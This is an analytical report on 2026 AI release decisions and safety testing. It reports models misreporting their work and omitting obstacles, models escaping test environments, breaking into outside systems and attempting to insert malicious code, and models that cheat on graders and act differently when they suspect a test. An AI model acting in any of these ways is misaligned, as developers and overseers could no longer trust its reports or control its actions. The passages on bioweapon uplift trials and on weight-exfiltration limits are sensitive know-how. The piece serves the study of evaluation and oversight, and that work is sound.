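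It is less clear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly and said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe both inside the company and when it ships a model to users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group advises on severe risks and the company's leaders decide. But that framework is mostly about dangerous abilities, and GPT-6.1 Astra's reported faults concerned honesty and obedience. OpenAI's leaders may have followed the framework's procedure, or the head of safety systems may have had enough authority to stop the launch.

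The decision applied to one model, not the whole 6.1 generation. Four weeks later, OpenAI published a system card for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The addendum includes tests of whether Terra obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving users, the two areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and another model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, fifty days after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first released model to reach "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

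In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that the models had become easier to jailbreak. It changed which high-risk requests they refuse, and Mowshowitz says this partly solved the problem.

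OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not always honest about what it had done, and seven weeks later released a model that was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles from its reports. The two decisions may be consistent. Omitting an obstacle may be a milder fault than misreporting an action, the increase may have been small, and GPT-6.1 Astra had also exceeded its instructions. To know whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models, an outsider would need their scores on the same tests and the score required to pass, but Jain described GPT-6.1 Astra's faults in words rather than scores.

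Changes in the tests make a comparison harder still. The contents of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from early September, list two tests of deception toward users, "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". In October, the card for *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) listed "Blocker Deception" alongside the broken search tool test, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also includes "Blocker Deception". A blocker is an obstacle that stops a piece of work, so this may be the test that revealed the omissions. It could be a new test or the old coding test under another name.

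Mowshowitz thought that the baseline, GPT-6 Astra, was itself "pretty misaligned", in which case matching it is a modest achievement. If OpenAI's standard is that a new model must not be much worse than the last one, small declines could add up. If, hypothetically, each model could be up to 5% more deceptive than its predecessor, ten releases could raise the rate of deception by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) without any of them failing. A fixed limit would prevent this, and OpenAI may well have one.

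Some of the procedural changes came before the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, so they cannot have been a response to it. OpenAI monitored everything Astra did, and by early September it had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case, used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

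On November 18, the day after the release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards at three stages. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when employees use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment once customers have access.

All these changes are to the controls around OpenAI's models. They do not show whether the company repaired GPT-6.1 Astra by further training or built GPT-6.2 Astra in some other way, so it is unclear whether OpenAI removed the faults or only got better at containing them.

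### What a halted release proves

Halting a release is much stronger evidence of fidelity than publishing a policy, because the company has to give something up. OpenAI gave up a launch that was weeks away at most, while its competitors were still releasing models. A review that existed only for show would be unlikely to lead to that decision. By contrast, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's regulator could never learn whether its stress test would hold up under pressure, because both firms always passed.

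The decision is also some evidence that OpenAI kept its May 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. Without such a rule, the halt would have been evidence only of good judgment, and a different manager might have decided differently.

But one halt is very weak evidence of how often OpenAI would do the same. Suppose a company halts some fraction *f* of the releases that fail its own tests. The chance that it halts the first one is *f*, so at the usual 95% level, a single halt rules out only values of *f* below 5%. Even this assumes that outsiders would have heard if the company had gone ahead despite a bad result. They probably would not, since a company has much more reason to announce a halt than to announce that it ignored a bad result.

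With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI acted on a warning, as it had not with GPT-4o, but a halted release is almost no evidence of how well a company's tests detect faulty models. For example, two companies might each test 20 models and halt one release. The first company's tests might have caught its only faulty model, while the second's caught one of five and the other four reached customers. Both companies halted one release, so telling them apart requires either evidence about the 19 models that passed, such as later incidents, or a trial in which researchers deliberately give a model a fault to see whether the tests detect it.

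It is also possible that GPT-6.1 Astra would not have done much harm. OpenAI did not release it, so nobody knows what its dishonesty would have led to or how much of it users would have caught. If the test measured a real fault that had little consequence, OpenAI gave up a launch without making anyone much safer.

A pass that follows an earlier failure may also be due to luck, because a developer that keeps adjusting and retesting its models gets more chances to pass. If a model that is still unreliable has a 20% chance of passing each round of tests, and the rounds are independent, the chance that it passes at least once in three rounds is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. OpenAI can guard against this by using new tests that played no part in the adjustments. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which is another reason to be careful with its results.

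### Models that never reach a release gate

Even a release gate with perfect tests can prevent only harm that follows a release, and several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models that broke into Hugging Face during an internal test had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also described models escaping from isolated test environments. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

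Ordinary internal use can be risky too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of employees a model trained for long tasks. The model behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

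This was a sensible use of a small trial, and the failures led to better tests. It also shows the weakness of adding another check before internal use. The model had passed the tests that existed when employees started working with it, so a check that relied on those tests would have approved it. Such a check needs to be followed by monitoring, and somebody has to be willing to withdraw a model that colleagues already rely on.

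In August, OpenAI did show some willingness to delay its own work for safety. After finding that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After the Hugging Face breach, it also stopped some frontier training for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and on August 28 it restarted a large run that it had paused. These measures did not depend on a release decision, so they addressed risks that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could not.

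The controls OpenAI described in November go further. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, reports that the company trains models without an internet connection. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. For research work, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

Thirty-five seconds is fast, but it is measured from when someone gives the order to stop. A faster stop would not have helped in the days before OpenAI linked the Hugging Face intrusion to its own test. The automatic halt is the more valuable of the two controls, provided the monitor detects the connection.

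The limits of release gates matter more if companies keep their strongest models to themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want training to stop.

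One proposal under discussion is to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally. The companies could still sell products based on the models' work in fields such as science and mathematics. Mills's sources are anonymous, and it is unclear what share of employees agree with them, but their concern is consistent with the companies' own disclosures about failures in testing.

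A company that adopted this proposal would comply with every release rule, because it would release nothing the rules were meant to stop, but its employees and their AI agents would keep using the models. If, for illustration, 40% of a model's risk came from internal use, even a perfect release gate could remove at most 60% of the risk. It might remove less, because a company that cannot sell a model has more computing power to run it for its own research. Outsiders would also know less about the model, since developers usually publish a system card only when they release a model.

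The companies responded differently to Mills. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Those requirements address the concern that executives will choose profit over safety at launch, but not the concern about models that stay inside the company. OpenAI's blocking evaluation before internal use is more relevant to the second concern.

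Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses models itself, and that it may slow down or hold back even when that is costly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August, when OpenAI paused some of its work, Anthropic insisted its own safeguards were solid enough for it not to slow down. By November, Anthropic could cite a recent model whose training it had delayed starting to allow for more security. Better security makes a model harder to steal and may make it harder for the model to get out by itself, but employees who work with the model every day would still depend on its alignment.

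## Anthropic's tests for help with biological weapons

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it had done worse than its predecessor in tests. In May 2025, Anthropic had acted on a less certain result when it released Claude Opus 4 with much stronger safeguards against misuse for biological weapons, although its tests had not established that the model needed them. By early 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests in this area, and the company had dropped the promise that made the results matter so much.

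### From the threshold to the safeguards

As of 2025, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had released all its models before Claude Opus 4 under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, a model needed ASL-3 if, compared with the tools of 2023, it could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic concentrated on biology because a pandemic could do the most damage.

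For the rule to prevent an attack, the tests must reveal what a model can do, and Anthropic must then apply the safeguards. The safeguards must stop the would-be attacker, who must also be unable to get the same help elsewhere, such as from another company's model.

The procedure for judging the results included some independence. One team tested the model and wrote a report, and a second team criticized the report. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided which level applied. Anthropic tested several versions of the model from different stages of training, including some without safety training, and included all their scores in the report.

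### What the tests measured

Most of the tests were "rule-out" tests, in which a low score indicates that a model is below the threshold. A "rule-in" test is meant to show that a model has crossed it, which is harder and usually requires a trial with human participants.

| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 33 questions about biological weapons | Concern if the model matches or beats experts on at least 27 | 17 |
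| Virology questions with images | Concern at or above the experts' average of 22.1% | Above |
| Two long virology tasks, five attempts each | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% |
| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Concern at human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Questioning by biosecurity experts | Written judgment, no fixed line | Substantially more risk in some areas |
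| Trial of people with and without the model | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable, 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |

These results conflict. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the weapons questions than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18. Anthropic, however, considered the human grading unreliable. Opus 4 exceeded the level that was supposed to rule a model in on one of the virology tasks. The experts, from the consulting firm Deloitte, questioned the model for three days and found that it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. No formula combined the six results, so the reviewers had to weigh them.

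### The trial of Claude Opus 4

The trial came closest to measuring what the threshold describes. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, and a group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%.

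Opus 4 multiplied the average score by about 2.5. This was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, so the model had technically passed, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

The size of the trial supports this decision. Anthropic reported plus or minus 13 percentage points alongside the averages for the control and Opus 4 groups. If this is the standard deviation among participants and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about 1.8 to 3.6 times, so the trial could not establish whether the improvement was above or below 2.8 times. With the same averages, each group would have needed about 117 people to bring the top of the interval down to 2.8.

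No model could have reached the upper line, a fivefold improvement, because people who averaged 25% without the model could at best quadruple their score. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points, because the group would have needed to score 105%. With this control group, the trial could clear a model or leave the result uncertain, but it could not show that a model had crossed the threshold.

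### Why Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4, it explained that its policy required the higher standard if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Opus 4 met the second condition. Anthropic called the step precautionary and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that the model did not need them.

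This is good evidence of fidelity, because the safeguards cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate users. The rule also limits the damage a poor test can do. Under a similar rule, a supervisor at the solvent tanks who got an unreadable meter result would have to keep the workers out.

Preparation made the rule easier to follow. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3, but the company decided to take steps toward the standard anyway because it expected that models released soon afterward might need it. Without that preparation, the reviewers would have had to choose between delaying Opus 4 and finding a reason to call it safe.

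### The same gate in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic describes CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

At the lower threshold, the result is largely predictable. Anthropic treated its June, July and September models as having CB-1 capabilities, and Anthropic (2026) had already acknowledged in February that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily. A test that nearly every new model passes is called saturated, and it provides little information about any one of them. If 99% of dangerous models and 95% of safe ones would pass, a reviewer who thought a model 50% likely to be dangerous should raise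 that estimate to only 51% when it passes.

By 2025, some of the tests no longer distinguished between models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 both beat the experts' average on the virology questions with images, but Anthropic still released both under ASL-2 because it considered that test saturated and based its decisions on other evidence.

Saturation does little harm at CB-1, because Anthropic applies safeguards by default when the tests cannot show that a model doesn't need them. In effect, the rule is now to put biology safeguards on every strong model, which Anthropic could do without testing. At CB-2, Anthropic still needs the tests to inform a real decision.

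| Model | Date | Anthropic's judgment on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Not crossed, with no more risk than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Not crossed, "with some uncertainty" |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Not crossed |

In 2025 Anthropic's doubt about Opus 4 was enough to trigger stronger safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, though with much less confidence than before, and it thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July Anthropic used Mythos 5 as the benchmark for clearing Opus 5, so any error about Mythos 5 carried over to Opus 5.

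Anthropic also updated its policy's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons during this period, according to the contents of its August *Risk Report* (2026). Whether the threshold rose or fell, the change makes the June and September judgments harder to compare.

CB-2 also has fewer automated tests. The April system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists several under CB-1 but only one under CB-2, along with expert questioning and two trials with human participants. The conclusion about Mythos 5.1 depended heavily on a few experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic gave outside testers an early version of that model to examine for other risks, but it disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological conclusion.

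The exercise for Mythos 5.2 is an example of what these experts judge. Participants had 16 hours to produce a research report with the model's help. One scenario concerned viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. But no report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

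Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, but asked what result would have shown that it had. Without a cutoff set in advance, each model can look like a modest improvement on the last, and reviewers may never conclude that one has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz doubted that this method would catch the decisive step ahead of time. With a fixed cutoff, outsiders could at least see whether Anthropic had moved it, though the unreachable fivefold criterion shows that a fixed cutoff is not enough by itself.

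### Whether the tests predict real help

A high score on a written plan may be a poor guide to what someone could do in a laboratory. In the Opus 4 trial, every participant's plan contained critical failures, even though access to the model had raised the average score substantially. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how improvement in such a trial translates into real-world assistance. Experts also disagreed about how much of a barrier the need for hands-on skill is.

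A person's chance of completing a project can rise much more, or much less, than their test score. Suppose a hypothetical project has ten essential steps, and the score is the chance of getting each step right. At 25%, the chance of getting all ten right is about one in a million (0.25¹⁰). At 63%, it is about 1% (0.63¹⁰). A score 2.5 times as high would then make success about ten thousand times as likely. If the project also required a manual skill that nobody can learn from text, the model's help might not improve the chance of success.

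A more direct test is to have people do laboratory work with and without a model. Anthropic supported a large randomized trial of this kind but reported in February 2026 that the evidence remained ambiguous. This gives little support to the idea that a model that passes the quick tests would greatly help someone in the laboratory. It does not show that the models are harmless either, because the help may have been small or the trial may have been unable to measure it.

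Laboratory trials are also slow enough that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a trial found that an old model clearly helped novices, the result would still be useful because a stronger successor probably would too, but a finding that the old model did not help would not show that the new one doesn't.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The case suggests that the danger is more than hypothetical. But it does not show how much Claude helped, and it involved scientists, while the trial of Opus 4 and the CB-1 threshold concern people with only basic training.

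### How well the safeguards work

The main ASL-3 safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read users' messages and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which would let an attacker get help with a whole project. They are not meant to stop the model from sharing single, commonly available facts.

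Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards blocked every harmful answer when it reran the biology prompts from its safety tests. But these prompts were direct requests in a single message, and a determined attacker would disguise them. Anthropic's own tests before launch suggested that the classifiers substantially reduced successful jailbreaks, though it expected people to find new ones and offered rewards to outsiders who reported them.

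Anthropic produced most of this evidence itself. An independent estimate would require an attack like the one the UK AI Security Institute made on GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity safeguards, plus data on how many real attackers give up. Anthropic's defenses blocked some scientists, but there is no count of the people they missed.

False alarms create pressure to loosen any such system. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work with both peaceful and harmful uses in fields such as virology and toxicology. The 85% figure doesn't show how many dangerous conversations are still blocked. Suppose the classifiers had been blocking 10,000 conversations a day, of which 10 were dangerous. An 85% cut leaves 1,500 blocks. If those include all 10 dangerous conversations,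 the change has only helped honest biologists, but if they include only 5, half of the dangerous conversations now get through.

Anthropic also sells the same underlying model in two forms. The public version, Fable, has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This reduces the harm from false alarms, but safety then depends partly on how well Anthropic vets applicants.

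Someone who stole the model's weights could bypass all of these controls, so ASL-3 also includes more than 100 security measures. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and a thief could send out only one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm, the theft would take more than 11 days. In May 2025, Anthropic described this control as preliminary and hoped eventually to make the limit low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very hard.

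### What Anthropic changed in 2026

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it was operating under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which Anthropic described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3.0, which separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The demanding safeguards for future models moved into the recommendations.

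Anthropic promised two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals for security and other safeguards. Anthropic called these public goals rather than "hard commitments" and said it would openly grade its progress on them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and describe any gap between its safeguards and its recommendations. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, which did not yet apply to the models of February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) has the same main parts.

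Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, it had expected its tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, which would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity", where the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low but could not show that it was high. Second, the US government had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the higher standards. The research organization RAND had concluded that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

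Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, went further and said the old promises had been a mistake. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models' weights from state-backed thieves in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it by a similar amount. He expected competitors to keep going, and he thought that without clear evidence of danger, a lone pause would look like a false alarm.

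Karnofsky still thought the policy had done some good by pushing many departments to cooperate on blocking jailbreaks. He believed Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance to them without something like it. But he thought that goal had been ambitious and achievable, while the next ones were too far out of reach for staff to plan toward. He also worried that the ASL-3 security standard had drawn attention to a few prominent measures, such as limits on outgoing data, at the expense of many small improvements. This can lead to means-ends decoupling, in which people work hard on the measures a standard names and neglect others.

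Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would do the company financial harm, and Anthropic withdrew this one before having to act on it. Anthropic had also been weakening the promise for some time. Collman, Rogero and Brewer noted in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that an earlier revision had removed a commitment to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause.

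In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organization GovAI takes a middle position. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, and considers the new reports valuable. But it notes that the reports rely largely on the company's own account, and worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return.

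### Changing the rule to match the practice

Rewriting a rule can remove a gap between policy and practice without making anyone safer. Suppose the chemical company requires a gas reading at every tank entry, but supervisors take one at only half of them. A reading prevents 40% of the poisonings that would otherwise happen at that entry, so the rule prevents 20% of all poisonings (0.5 × 0.4). The company then changes the rule to require readings at only half of entries. Fidelity rises to 100%, but the number of poisonings stays the same because the new rule doesn't cover the other half of entries, so its efficacy is only 20%.

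Anthropic's revision differs from this example because the company changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it had not yet broken the promise. But the effect on a future model is similar. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that state-backed hackers could steal and misuse. Continuing without adequate security would have violated version 2.2, but version 3.0 allows it if the company describes the gap in a Risk Report. The hackers' chance of success is the same under both versions, unless the old rule would have made Anthropic stop.

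The main dispute is whether the old rule would have delayed a dangerous model. Karnofsky did not believe that any leading developer would pause for long because of such a rule. If he is right, the rule offered little protection, and withdrawing it mainly corrected a false impression. But if it would have delayed even one dangerous model by a few months, withdrawing it removed real protection.

The revision could still improve safety indirectly. Reviewers may report danger more frankly if they no longer fear that an honest finding will stop the company, and publishing the gap gives governments and customers something to act on. Anthropic could have hidden the gap by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected that option. These benefits depend on someone responding to the reports, however, and version 3.0 requires less of a response from Anthropic itself than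 the previous version did.

None of this makes the biology tests better at detecting danger. Publishing version 3.0 did not reduce the ambiguity that Anthropic cited as a reason to loosen the policy.

### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote their critique for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, but the views are their own. They examined five companies' frameworks that predate the release of Opus 4 and objected to the whole method of listing dangers, testing for each one and continuing if the tests find none of them.

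A test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a better prompt or later training may bring it out. Collman and colleagues complain that the frameworks still treat a low score as reassurance and give no estimate of how often the tests miss an ability. For example, if there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and the tests miss 30% of dangerous models but never flag a safe one, a clean result still leaves a 7% chance that the model is dangerous (0.06 ÷ 0.86).

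Their second complaint is that the companies identify particular risks but never estimate the total risk. Anthropic's policy called for a compelling case that no single danger outside its tests was substantial. But 50 unexamined dangers, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, add up to a risk of about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Anthropic itself had named highly persuasive AI as a danger it did not understand well enough to include.

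Collman and colleagues want each developer to publish its estimate of the total risk, the error rates of its tests, and the level of risk at which it would stop. They point out that NASA often publishes such figures. They suspect that AI companies avoid doing so because honest numbers would alarm investors and lawmakers.

An obvious objection to estimating the chance of a disaster is that nobody can calculate it for a disaster nobody has imagined, so a number would only make a guess look scientific. Figures can also create false confidence, as when economists called the risk of insolvency at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac "effectively zero". Collman and colleagues answer that even a rough guess is more useful than no estimate, because a 20% chance calls for different decisions than a 0.2% chance. A published number also gives critics something definite to dispute.

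The decision on Opus 4 is a better reply. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards because the tests might have missed something, rather than treating a score below its line as proof of safety. A developer that takes false negatives seriously should do this. A framework can therefore allow for unreliable tests without putting a probability on them, provided that doubt triggers the safeguards. Anthropic's later Risk Report also partly meets the critics' demands, at least for the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. In it, Anthropic grades its main claims in terms such as "very unlikely" and includes a section on how they could be wrong.

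This reply is much weaker for CB-2, where Anthropic admitted doubt but still concluded that its models did not reach the threshold. It also leaves a disagreement about how to judge a framework. Karnofsky asks whether it makes a company safer than it would otherwise have been, and the classifiers are a reasonable example of that. Collman and colleagues ask whether the remaining risk is low enough to justify continuing. Anthropic's safeguards could make the company safer and still leave too much risk to justify continuing.

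## Tests in which a model misjudges or detects that it is being tested

Anthropic's biology tests measure what a model can do for someone who asks for help, while alignment tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it lies about its work or goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment test results. These results can inform a release decision only if the model behaves in the test much as it will in use. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on tests that somebody built, and the claim is only as sound as those tests.

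The surgical teams in the WHO checklist study may have worked more carefully because they knew about the study. Similarly, if a model recognizes an alignment test and behaves better than usual, the test understates the danger. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may instead behave worse, because it expects nobody to get hurt. In 2026, two of Anthropic's models described their surroundings as a simulation while connected to the real internet.

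### How well models recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models the same five questions about where each transcript came from.

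The usual score for such a task is the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. In Needham and colleagues' study, scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model took actions as an agent instead of just answering.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For each of the three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the transcripts and questions were different.

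Li and colleagues found that questions worded to suit one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models. They therefore picked the best questions for each model from a list of 20. All the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use, so a careless choice of transcripts can also change the ranking.

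Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

A model that scores high at detecting tests makes a safety test misleading only if it behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 75% of tests and 15% of real tasks, which is consistent with an AUROC of about 0.89. If it cheats on 10% of tasks when it suspects nothing and never cheats when it suspects a test, it will cheat in 2.5% of tests (0.25 × 10%) but 8.5% of real tasks (0.85 × 10%). If it cheats just as often when it suspects a test, the rate will be 10% in both settings.

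### Whether recognition changes behavior

Earlier research suggested that recognizing a possible test changed most models' behavior little. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% between their compliance when observed and when unobserved. It also cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that a model's behavior changed little when it wrote that it was in a test.

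A model's written answers are a poor guide to whether it has recognized a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose internal activity can be inspected. In every model, they found an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations fairly well. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the internal signal and the written signs was always below 0.19. Test questions also differ from ordinary chat in style, so the signal may partly reflect style rather than a belief about being in a test. Even so, a developer that counts only written mentions could miss many cases in which a model recognizes a test.

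*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic tool for examining a model's internal activity. One copy of the model is trained to describe the activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description, so a better reconstruction requires a more informative description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not state this in its output.

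The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports how often a model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. An investigator used interpretability tools to review the model's internal activity in each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scored the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant there was such a connection. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

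These figures come from a critique by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which objects that the card gives almost no estimate of in which direction or by how much awareness changed the model's behavior. The objection is a good one, because the 43% hardly matters if awareness only changed how Mythos 5.2 phrased a refusal, but the audit result is badly misleading if awareness made the model hide serious misconduct in even a few of those transcripts.

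A researcher can measure the effect by changing what the model believes while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that did this with Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2. The task offered a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating. In some runs, an extra line at the start of the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

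| Model | Took the shortcut, no extra line | Took the shortcut, with the line | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −79% |

The older model almost ignored the line, while the newer one cheated about a fifth as often. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and its author calls it very tentative, but it fits a second observation. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark of such traps, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, and peralice's impression was that it exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. A reviewer who saw only the benchmark would have concluded that Fable 5.2 cheats about a third as often as Opus 5.5 in general.

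### What the tests can still establish

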